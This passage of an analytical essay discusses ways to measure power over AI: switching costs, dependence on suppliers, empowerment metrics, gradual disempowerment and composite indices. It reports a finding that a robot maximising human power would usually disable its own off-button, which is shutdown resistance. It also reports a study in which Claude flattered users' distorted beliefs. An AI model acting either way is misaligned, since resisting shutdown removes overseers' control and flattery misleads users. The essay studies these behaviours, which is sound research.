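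Even a good alternative doesn't help much if moving to it is slow or expensive. Competition campaigners expect this to become a bigger problem as people move from chatbots to *personal agents*, AI systems that can send emails, make bookings and buy things for them. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, Von Thun argues that most people can change chatbots fairly easily, but that an agent that knows its user's preferences and works through their bank, calendar and email accounts is much harder to leave. He also points out that Google bundles its agent with Android and Microsoft bundles its own with Office.

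Suppose an assistant is worth £20 a month to a user, and a rival at the same price is worth £18. If the assistant is a chatbot, switching takes an hour, which the user values at £15. Over a year, the supplier could charge an extra £39 before the user would gain by leaving (£24 for the better product and £15 for the time spent switching). If the assistant is an agent and switching takes 12 hours, the supplier could charge an extra £204 (£24 plus £180), although the rival is just as good as before.

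These figures are invented, and von Thun gives no measurements. He accepts that the market for agents is still competitive. A researcher could measure how much users dislike switching by offering randomly chosen users different sums to use another agent for a month and recording which offers they accept. If most who switched kept the new agent after the payments stopped, habit or a low opinion of the rival had probably been holding them back, and a rule making data easier to transfer might do less than its supporters hope.

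### The first day and the following months

Italy provided the best-known test of a sudden loss of access. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until late April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected hourly output on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries. They subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy to remove the effect of anything that affected programmers across Europe at the time.

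Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered. If it recovered completely, the loss over a month of 20 working days was about 5 per cent. Which figure to use depends on whether the question is about a crisis or an ordinary month.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose, so some programmers were probably still using ChatGPT. The recovery therefore does not show that Italians had found a good substitute. Account closures by a developer would be harder to evade than a block based on location.

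The initial fall may not be reliable either. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) examined the daily output of more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced users did worse on routine tasks. Different samples and measures of output may explain the contrast, but it is too simple to say that the ban halved productivity. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time, and people have since had much longer to build their work around AI.

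Outages are useful to researchers because they happen without warning and for reasons unrelated to what users are doing. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just released news. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news. But an outage lasts only hours, and most people will wait for the service to return rather than look for another, so the study measures only the short-term loss.

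The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would be a poor test of dependence. It lasted nineteen days, which was long enough for people to switch, but the model had been available for only three days before that, so few customers could have reorganised their work around it.

Losses can also grow over time. The gallium factory loses nothing until its stocks run out. A company that keeps an old version of a model loses little on the first day and more with each new version its competitors get. A researcher should therefore estimate the loss on the first day, the loss after customers have adjusted, and how long the adjustment takes.

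### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

A dispute in 2026 looked likely to provide another test. Cursor is a tool for writing software using several companies' models. In August, SpaceX, which also owns the developer SpaceXAI, completed its purchase of Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to withdraw its models on 12 November and would not supply any future models before then. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

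Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). If that were also their share of spending, the cut-off formula would give a loss of 2.6 per cent with σ = 3, and 11 per cent with σ = 1.5. Their share of value could be higher, because programmers may save the most expensive models for their hardest problems. Truell was also trying to persuade OpenAI to change its mind, and had good reason to understate how much Cursor depended on it.

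The average also hides differences between users. If one user in twenty relied entirely on OpenAI's models and the other nineteen never used them, those nineteen would lose nothing if the models were withdrawn. For the one who relied on them, s is 1 and the formula gives an infinite loss, even if that person could have chosen Claude from a menu. Because the formula's estimate of people's alternatives is based on what they already buy, it gives the same result for a loyal customer as for one who has no alternative.

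Listing what users could have done is more informative. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) describes three options. Users could connect their own OpenAI account, but they would pay separately and it would not work with Cursor's autocomplete or background agents. They could install OpenAI's own coding extension inside Cursor. Or they could use another company's model. The last option depended on rivals having enough compute. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that an Anthropic co-founder said his company would keep increasing the compute it devoted to Claude in Cursor. Most users would probably have lost little on the first day. The ban on future models might have hurt them more, at least until a rival matched each new one.

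The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed Cursor as Grok Build. The product kept OpenAI's models and gained Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement also has stronger protections on how customers can use the models and their outputs.

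OpenAI may have won those protections by threatening to leave, but neither company has explained the change. Clubic repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped OpenAI would rent its data centres, as Anthropic already does for a reported $1.25 billion a month. If those guesses are right, each company depended on the other for more than a coding tool. A 5 per cent share of traffic would then be weak evidence of which company had the stronger position.

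### Fading skills and missing alternatives

Stead and Hobbs write that a society can become dependent on AI either because the technology becomes essential to how the society functions or because the alternatives disappear. People's own skills are one of those alternatives, and they can fade even when there are many competing products.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Some students practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, and the rest had no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but when the researchers took it away for an exam, its users scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had practised without AI. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by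 127 per cent and largely avoided the harm. Whoever designs a tutor can therefore affect how well its users manage without it, although one set of school exams can't show how long the effect lasts.

Experienced professionals may also lose skill when they use AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres introduced the technology and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

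If skills fade, a hospital's performance before it had AI is no longer a good estimate of its outside option. A researcher who used the pre-AI figure of 28.4 per cent as the baseline would underestimate the loss from a cut-off by six percentage points. The remedy would also differ, because a second supplier protects the hospital if the first one leaves but doesn't keep its doctors practised at working without AI.

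Even with three interchangeable suppliers, the hospital would have to rely on its doctors alone if a regulator suspended all three at once, and those doctors now find fewer growths than they did before the hospital used any supplier.

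## Measuring what ordinary people can still affect

Patients at that hospital would appear in almost none of the measures so far. They own no chips, have no votes at a developer and cannot switch a model off. Two quantities describe what they can affect: what a person can achieve for themselves, such as getting an operation or a loan, and what people can make institutions do, such as changing how a hospital decides whom to treat first. One can rise while the other falls. If a state used AI to run its services very well, its citizens might get almost everything they asked for but lose the ability to change who runs the services.

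### Empowerment

In information theory, *empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can determine its later situation. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, with actions going in at one end and later situations coming out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel in bits:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, S is the situation that follows, and I(A; S) is how much someone would learn about the action from seeing only the situation. "Max" means the calculation uses the mix of actions that makes this figure largest.

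Suppose a benefits website has four buttons. If each opens a different page, the claimant's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of them open the same page, only three results are possible and empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. If all four open the same page, it is zero. Unreliable buttons also reduce empowerment. With two buttons that each open the other's page one time in ten, it is 0.53 bits instead of 1. As *Empowerment* (2013) explains, the measure depends only on what an agent could do, not on what it does, so a claimant who never presses a button scores the same as one who does.

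Empowerment does not depend on what the claimant wants, so it is easy to apply but can mislead. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has three moves and might want any of four things. With one interface, the person can flip seven switches that affect none of the four. Each move flips one switch or does nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. With the other, the person can get whichever of the four things they want, but only 13 sequences are possible, or 3.7 bits. The useless switches therefore score far higher on empowerment than the helpful interface. A council could similarly raise its residents' measured empowerment by letting them redesign its website while an AI system rejected their claims.

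The measure can still reveal harm to people whose goals nobody knows. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a grid containing a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that could move boxes out of the way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. They used a version of the measure based on the actions people actually take. The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on the same layouts.

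A manager's scheduling assistant could have this effect in an office by repeatedly booking the few good meeting rooms. The simulations don't measure how often real assistants do this, but they show why a study that covers only an assistant's users could overestimate the assistant's benefit to people in general.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, bring goals back in. They don't try to find out what a person wants. Instead, they list goals the person might have, and estimate the chance of reaching each one if the person pursued it. One person's power, W, is then:

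W = log₂(V₁^ζ + V₂^ζ + … + Vₙ^ζ)

Here V₁ is the chance of reaching the first goal, and n is the number of goals. The exponent ζ is above 1, which gives extra weight to reliability. Heitzig and Potham set it to 2 in their experiment. With ζ = 2, someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of reaching each of four goals has 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

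Heitzig and Potham's model of choice allows for human error, so extra options can reduce a person's power. Suppose someone picks the option they want nine times in ten when there are two, and makes more mistakes as options are added. In the model, their power peaks at 1.3 bits with eight options. With 20, they would pick the one they want less than a third of the time, and their power would fall to 1.0 bits.

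To combine different people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that counts inequality against the total:

U = −(2^(−ξW₁) + 2^(−ξW₂) + …)^η

W₁ and W₂ are the power of the first and second person. U is always negative, and a value closer to zero is better. A higher ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power, and a higher η penalises swings over time more heavily. The paper sets ξ to 1 and η to 1.1. Long-term human power is the expected sum of U over future moments, with later moments counting slightly less.

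In Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the total for a given moment is instead in bits:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξW₁) + 2^(−ξW₂) + …)

They derive this from axioms, one of which is that adding an all-powerful person to the population should leave the total unchanged.

Suppose Ann and Ben can each reach four goals with certainty. Then AI agents come on the market. Ann can afford a good one and can now reach 32 goals. Ben can't afford one, and he can now reach only two because offices have replaced their service counters with systems built for agents.

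| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's power | 2 bits | 5 bits |
| Ben's power | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Simple sum | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| U (2025 version) | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| P (2026 version) | 1.00 bits | 0.91 bits |

The simple sum rises by half, but both of Heitzig and Potham's totals get worse. The sum inside the brackets was 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 before the change and is 1/32 + 1/2 ≈ 0.53 after it. If Ann could reach even more goals, her term would shrink towards zero but the sum would stay above 0.5, so no gain for her could make up for Ben's loss.

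This protection is weaker in a large population. With ξ = 1, gains to one other person who started with 1 bit cannot make up for taking away someone's last choice between two goals, but gains to two such people can outweigh it. Protecting that last choice against gains to 1,000 such people would take a ξ of about 10. P also falls as the population grows. A town of 2,000 people has a P one bit lower than a town of 1,000 whose residents have the same abilities, so a researcher comparing towns should replace the sum in the formula with an average.

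### Limits of the goal-based measure

The result can depend on how the researcher lists the goals. Suppose one of Ben's two remaining goals is to watch a film. If the researcher splits it into 50 goals, one for each film he could watch, his measured power rises from 1 bit to 5.7 bits, although he can do nothing new. The measure also treats all goals alike, so being able to appeal against an eviction counts for no more than being able to watch one of those films. Weighting the goals could fix this, but someone would have to choose the weights.

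The chances come from a model of the world, which has to predict what would happen if people pursued goals they may never have tried to reach. Heitzig and Potham designed the metric as an objective for AI systems, and they warn that a system might adopt a convenient but inaccurate model and so overestimate how much power people have. A company that scored its own product would also be tempted to use such a model.

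The metric also counts abilities that people have only while an AI system helps them. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, a robot pursuing this objective would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. They suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will fail or turn against people. A researcher who only wants to measure power could calculate the metric with and without the system, and the difference would be one form of the cut-off loss.

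The evidence so far comes from very simple settings. In a 2025 experiment, one simulated person stood behind a locked door on a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that a system can pursue the objective in a tiny world, but an experiment with only one person couldn't test how the objective deals with inequality.

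Records of real use could replace some of the modelling. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose estimating how strongly users' goals affect outcomes by comparing the share of sessions in which users achieve their goal with the share in which a randomly chosen goal would have been met (the chance rate). Suppose a benefits website handles ten kinds of request, users succeed 80 per cent of the time, and the chance rate is 12 per cent. The outcomes then carry at least 1.8 bits of information about what users wanted, out of a possible 3.3. If success fell to 50 per cent and the chance rate stayed the same, the minimum would fall to 0.6 bits. A website that reliably gave everybody the wrong service would also score above zero, so the success rate must accompany the score. The records would also omit people who gave up before logging in.

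### Being needed

A person can have many options and still be unable to influence the institutions that provide those options. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that human influence over these institutions could slowly disappear without a coup or a rebellion by machines.

They think economies and states serve people for two reasons: people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions need people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its population healthy, educated and in work. It needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and whose families live among the people they might have to act against. It also needs officials, who use their own judgement in applying the law.

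If AI systems did all this work, governments would have less reason to care what people want. Competition would push companies and states towards automation even if their leaders were uneasy about it, since a company that insisted on slow human decisions could lose to one that didn't. If people lost influence in one area, they could then lose it in another. For instance, companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of the money on influencing labour law.

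Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may become richer while they make a smaller share of economic decisions, so average income would be a poor warning sign. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar danger the *intelligence curse*, by analogy with the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil income. If the powerful get their income from AI, they have less reason to invest in people. In the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, Rose Hadshar applies the same reasoning to people trying to seize power.

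The comparison with oil states supports only part of this argument. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in politics. Norway was a democracy before it found its large oil reserves and still is one. A state that doesn't need its people's taxes may still provide for them, and strong institutions may survive the change.

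### Votes, law and access to AI

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while hospitals, armies and building sites still needed people, workers there would keep much of their leverage.

Voting may also protect people whom the economy doesn't need. Most pensioners don't work, but governments in many democracies hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. The economies of the Gulf states could hardly function without migrant workers, yet these workers have little political influence, partly because employers can replace any one of them. Being needed as a group therefore gives people much less leverage if they can't vote or organise.

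Kulveit and colleagues would reply that elections could continue but matter less and less, because politicians would rely on AI systems to write the laws and carry them out. A vote also has to be enforced. In December 2024, the president of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, but its members managed to meet and vote down the declaration within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Parliament had the legal right to end martial law, but it might not have been able to use that right if the troops had been machines that obeyed at once.

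So the disagreement is largely about who would carry out a decision that the government disliked. Votes and law should keep most of their force as long as carrying out such a decision takes many people who can refuse the government's orders. Voters still have time to pass laws that keep people in those roles.

AI could strengthen individuals too. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can use it to prepare an appeal, and a small campaign group can use it to analyse a thousand-page budget. How much they gain depends on how the other side uses AI, since a housing office could use it to reject the extra appeals. A researcher could offer AI help to randomly chosen tenants and compare how often they and other tenants succeed. A second trial, offering the help to every tenant in randomly chosen towns, would show whether the advantage lasts once housing offices respond.

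### Indicators of leverage

No single figure shows how much institutions need people, but four indicators would cover most of the argument.

| Indicator | Recent value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | US: about 60%, according to Kulveit and colleagues | Counts a chief executive's salary as labour |
| Government revenue that depends on wages | US federal government, 2024: between 35% and 84% | Income tax also falls on investments |
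| Output lost in a strike | No general figure | Workers choose when to strike |
| Official functions that could run without staff | No general figure | What could run may not be legal |

Labour's share of US income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so earlier waves of automation did not remove workers' place in the economy. Definitions vary, and the International Labour Organization puts the worldwide share at about 52 per cent. The share may be a late warning, because workers could lose their bargaining power before their pay falls. The share also would not reveal a shift in pay from millions of clerks to a few thousand highly paid engineers.

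The range for government revenue comes from the US budget. In financial year 2024, payroll taxes raised about 35 per cent of federal revenue and individual income tax raised about 49 per cent. Income tax covers wages, but also investment gains and some business profits, so the share of revenue that comes from work is somewhere between 35 and 84 per cent. A researcher could narrow the range with tax records that separate these kinds of income.

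The number of days lost to strikes is hard to interpret, because workers who rarely strike may be content or may know they would lose. How much work a strike stops is more informative. Suppose a strike at a port once halted 95 per cent of its containers, and after automation a similar strike halts 40 per cent. The dockers have lost leverage even if their wages haven't changed. But if 20 technicians can now stop the whole port, leverage has moved to them, and they may have more than the dockers did. Hollywood's writers still had plenty of leverage in 2023, when a 148-day strike won them limits on how studios could use AI.

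To measure how far a government could run without staff, a researcher would list its functions, such as paying pensions, making arrests and counting votes. For each one, they would record whether it could continue for a month if all its staff stayed at home, and how many people would have to refuse before it stopped. The second figure is more important for measuring the staff's leverage, because an office that has automated nine-tenths of its work may still need a hundred people to approve its decisions, while another may need only one. The researcher should also report each function separately, because automating arrests is much more dangerous than automating pension payments.

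### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

People can lose influence without losing any options if an AI system leads them to want the wrong things or believe something false. Goal-based measures would miss this, because they count the goals a person could reach and ignore how the person came to choose one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this loss in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

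They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A prisoner could be empowered in this sense and a millionaire disempowered. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe. In a test, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

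About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgements or important personal decisions were rarer, though each kind occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort beliefs.

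They also searched for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it. These rates are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking an assistant's advice may never tell it.

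Claude misled people most often by agreeing too readily with what they already believed, including claims that they were victims of an elaborate conspiracy, and rarely by inventing things. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone seeking advice on a marriage.

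The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how much difference Claude made. Some of these users might have got equally bad advice from a friend or an internet forum. The study also counts conversations, not people, covers one week of one company's product, and relies on that company's own models to rate the conversations. It is still the largest source of direct evidence of its kind, and other developers could repeat it on their own assistants.

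In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kinds of people who leave feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that judged its assistant by such ratings would miss the problem, and training the assistant on them could make it worse.

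## Comparing the measures on one case and reporting the result

Different measures of power over AI can give very different results for the same company. Applying several of them to one invented market shows why.

### Four companies in one market

Suppose a country buys all its AI services from three suppliers. A gets 60 per cent of the spending, B gets 30 and C gets 10. A fourth company, D, sells no AI services. It makes a cooling pump that all three suppliers need in their data centres, and no other company makes one that fits.

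The suppliers vote on a common technical standard in proportion to their sales, and a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes to pass. A is also about to release a feature that turns nurses' spoken notes into patient records. B will have an equivalent feature two months later.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI spending | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Banzhaf score in votes on the standard | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | No vote |
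| Price multiplier if the company leaves, σ = 5 | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.03 | No price once pumps run out |
| Price multiplier if the company leaves, σ = 2 | 2.50 | 1.43 | 1.11 | No price once pumps run out |
| Service lost if the company leaves, σ = 5 | 20% | 9% | 3% | 75% |
| Service lost if the company leaves, σ = 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Delay if the company withholds the feature | 2 months | None | None | Does not make it |

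The spending shares give an HHI of 4,600, the same concentration as a market with about 2.2 equal suppliers. D adds nothing to the index because the country's hospitals and offices never pay D directly.

B has three times C's share, yet they have the same Banzhaf score, which counts how often a voter's departure would make a winning group lose. A can pass a proposal with either of them, and B and C together can't pass one without A, so B's extra votes make no difference. This result depends on the voting rule as much as on the companies. If a proposal needed three-quarters of the votes, A would need B, so A and B would score 1/2 each and C would score zero. With a simple majority, A would decide everything alone.

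The choice of index matters less here. The Shapley-Shubik and Johnston indices both give A 67 per cent and B and C 17 per cent each. The Johnston index, one of those Abeltino and colleagues review, divides the credit for each winning group among the members it needs to win. All three indices rank A first and B and C equal.

The price multipliers come from the cut-off formula, where a higher σ means that suppliers are easier to replace. The service lost is how much less a fixed budget buys. For a supplier with share s:

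service lost = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 2, the exponent is 1 and the service lost equals the supplier's share. Someone who measures dependence by market share is therefore assuming, probably without knowing it, that σ is 2. If σ is 5, A's 60 per cent share makes the country look three times as dependent on A as it is.

The formula doesn't work for D, so D's figure comes from a timetable. Suppose each pump lasts a year, the suppliers replace their pumps in a steady rotation and keep three months' spares, and a rival would need three years to start production. If D stopped deliveries, the services would run normally for three months, shrink steadily to nothing over the next 12 and stay off for the remaining 21. The country would lose 27 of 36 months of service, or 75 per cent.

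On the first day, though, losing A would do far more damage than losing D. Losing D would become more damaging in the sixth month if σ is 5, and in the eleventh if σ is 2. If σ is 1.5, the country would lose 84 per cent of its service if A left, which is more than it would lose over the three years without D.

D's position is plausible. Akimitsu cites research by Barrot and Sauvagnat, which found that when a natural disaster damages a supplier, its customers suffer large losses, mainly if the input is specific and hard to replace.

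The last row covers a much smaller decision than leaving the market. If A withholds the nurses' feature, the country gets B's version two months later, though A's customers might wait longer because they would have to switch to B. B's influence over the feature is zero because A's version will be out before B has anything to withhold. A company can therefore hold most of a market and still have little influence over whether a particular capability appears.

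### A profile or a single number

A researcher can report the result as a *profile*, which keeps the measures separate, or as a *composite indicator*, which combines them into one score. A minister who asks which company is the most powerful may prefer one score to seven rows. The usual guide to composite indicators is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, wrote it with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

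The guide has ten steps. The researcher defines what the index should measure, chooses the data, fills gaps, looks for overlapping indicators, puts the indicators on a common scale, and weights and combines them into a score. The researcher then tests how much the score depends on those choices, breaks the score down into its parts, compares it with other indicators and presents it.

To put measures on a common scale, or *normalise* them, one common method gives the lowest value a score of 0 and the highest a score of 1:

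score = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The next table applies this to two of the measures, with σ at 5, and then combines them with two different sets of weights.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending, rescaled | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Service lost, rescaled | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Composite, 50% weight on each | **0.62** | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
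| Composite, 30% on share and 70% on service lost | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.05 | **0.70** |

A ranks first with equal weights of 50 per cent, and D ranks first when the weight on market share falls to 30 per cent. The two change places at 43 per cent. The data cannot show whether 50 or 30 per cent is correct. The OECD calls all weights value judgements, including equal weights, whatever method produces them.

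Equal weights can also favour one factor when several indicators measure it. Suppose the researcher adds two indicators, each company's share of users and its share of AI traffic. Three of the four indicators now mostly measure size, so equal weights put 75 per cent of the total on size, and A beats D easily. The OECD suggests checking for correlated indicators, but it warns against dropping one just because it is correlated with another. In an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website had a correlation of 0.88, but a case could still be made for counting both.

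Another option, giving more weight to the most reliable data, would move D down the ranking merely because its power is hard to measure. Spending, which appears in companies' accounts, would count for more than the service lost, which depends on a guess about σ and a timetable for an unbuilt factory.

How the scores are combined also affects the result. In a weighted average, a high score on one measure makes up for a low score on another. A geometric average multiplies the scores together, so D's zero for market share gives it a total of zero, however much harm it could do. If the researcher instead normalises by rank, D ties with B, because ranks show only that D's withdrawal would do the most damage, not that it would do nearly four times as much as A's.

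An *uncertainty analysis* repeats the calculation with many plausible choices and reports the range of results. A *sensitivity analysis* then identifies the choices that cause most of the variation. In this case, the weight on market share at which A and D swap ranks falls from 43 per cent to 19 per cent if σ is 2. If all weights from 0 to 100 per cent are equally likely, and so are the two values of σ, A comes first 69 per cent of the time. Reporting that figure is more honest than reporting either ranking, although the figure still depends on which weights the researcher thought plausible.

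Even with better weights, adding market share to the service lost in the example would be a mistake, because market share is something a company has and the service lost is something it can do to people. The OECD criticises innovation indices that make the same mistake by adding research spending, an input, to the number of new products, a result.

For power over AI, a profile is usually the better main result. Journalists and politicians may ignore a table, so a researcher may still want to publish a composite. The researcher should then show the separate measures beside it and state the weights at which the order of the leaders changes.

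Composite indices of AI have begun to include some of these tests. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents the AI Pluralism Index, which scores AI producers and systems on how far affected people can shape their goals, data, safeguards and use. Mushkani reports how much raters agreed, how complete the data were, how the scores compare with other indices and how much they depend on the method. The index doesn't measure how powerful a company is, so a dominant developer could score well by letting others have a say.

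### Asking a panel to choose the measures

A panel would choose the indicators and methods for the AI Power Disparity Index using the Delphi method, in which panelists answer repeated questionnaires anonymously. The facilitators would start with people they know from industry, universities, government and civil society, and ask them to suggest others. Since this tends to produce a panel of like-minded people, the facilitators would then use open calls and professional networks to recruit whoever was missing.

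In the first round, the panel would openly discuss what the index should capture and whether it is feasible. In later rounds, the facilitators would ask which groups of actors to include, which indicators and data to use, how to handle missing data, whether the measures are comparable, and who should publish the results. Between rounds, they would report how much support each idea had. They would stop when the answers settled, then draft the index and ask the panel for final comments.

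The designers chose this method partly because some panel members would have power over others. In an open meeting, a campaigner might defer to a famous professor or to a company that funds their work. Anonymity reduces that pressure, but it doesn't stop a company from sending more people or relying on private data that the other members can't check.

Enough panellists from one company can change the ranking, even if they answer sincerely. Suppose A would rather not rank first, because the top company may attract regulators. Ten independent panellists give market share weights of 35, 38, 40, 42, 44, 46, 48, 50, 55 and 60 per cent. The median is 45, which puts A first. If five of A's employees join the panel and all answer 10, the median falls to 40 and D comes first. People who work at a large supplier may sincerely think the real bottleneck is somewhere else.

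Repeated rounds could make this worse, because panellists who see a lower median may lower their own answers. People whose employers pay for their time may also find it easier to stay until the last round. A simple precaution is to publish the result again with each group of participants left out in turn, so readers can see whether, for example, removing the industry members changes who comes first. Companies should still be included, because they know things about their systems and contracts that outsiders don't.

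### Checking a finished measurement

A report should state the baseline for each counterfactual figure. A's two-month figure is the delay caused by A withholding the feature instead of releasing it on time. It doesn't measure the effect of A never having existed, in which case B might have taken far longer.

Each estimate also needs a range. With σ between 2 and 5, the country would lose between 20 and 60 per cent of its service if A left. If the rival pump factory took two years instead of three, the loss from D's withdrawal over the same three years would fall from 75 to 42 per cent. The two ranges overlap, so the researcher can say only that D's withdrawal would probably do more harm.

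It helps to test a measure on cases with known outcomes. Someone measuring control over a company could apply the measure to OpenAI, using only facts available the week before the board dismissed Sam Altman, and check whether it identifies the employees as able to reverse the decision. Someone measuring dependence could try to predict how Italian programmers' output changed when they lost access to ChatGPT. Researchers should choose these cases before calculating any scores, so that they don't keep only the ones that fit. Agreement with other indices is weaker evidence, because two indices that both count chips will give similar results even if chips are a poor guide to power.

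A ranking should also hold under reasonable changes to the market's boundaries, or come with an explanation of why it doesn't. Suppose C specialises in medicine and has 70 per cent of hospitals' spending, while B has 20 and A has 10. C is then the largest supplier to hospitals, although it is the smallest in the country as a whole. If A and B are based in the same foreign country, grouping suppliers in the national market by home country gives shares of 90 and 10 per cent and raises the HHI from 4,600 to 8,200.

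Companies may try to influence a measure once it affects them. If A split into two companies with 30 per cent each, the HHI would fall from 4,600 to 2,800. In votes on the standard, any three of the four companies could pass a proposal and no two could, so each would have a Banzhaf score of 1/4. A's two halves would together score 1/2, down from 3/5. If the same people still ran both halves, only the legal structure would have changed.

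Splitting can also raise a score. If the standard required unanimity, A would score 1/3 as one company and 1/2 as two, although it would hold the same veto in both cases. In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) worked out how far a voter can change its score by dividing its votes among several identities. According to *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021), large voters who split can't push their combined Shapley-Shubik score above twice their share of the votes. The Banzhaf index has no such limit. Counting companies under common control as one prevents this manipulation.

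Secret agreements are harder to account for. Suppose C could release its own version of the nurses' feature ten months after A's planned date. If A and B privately agree to withhold their versions, the delay grows from two months to ten, but an outsider who assumes they compete will still report two months.

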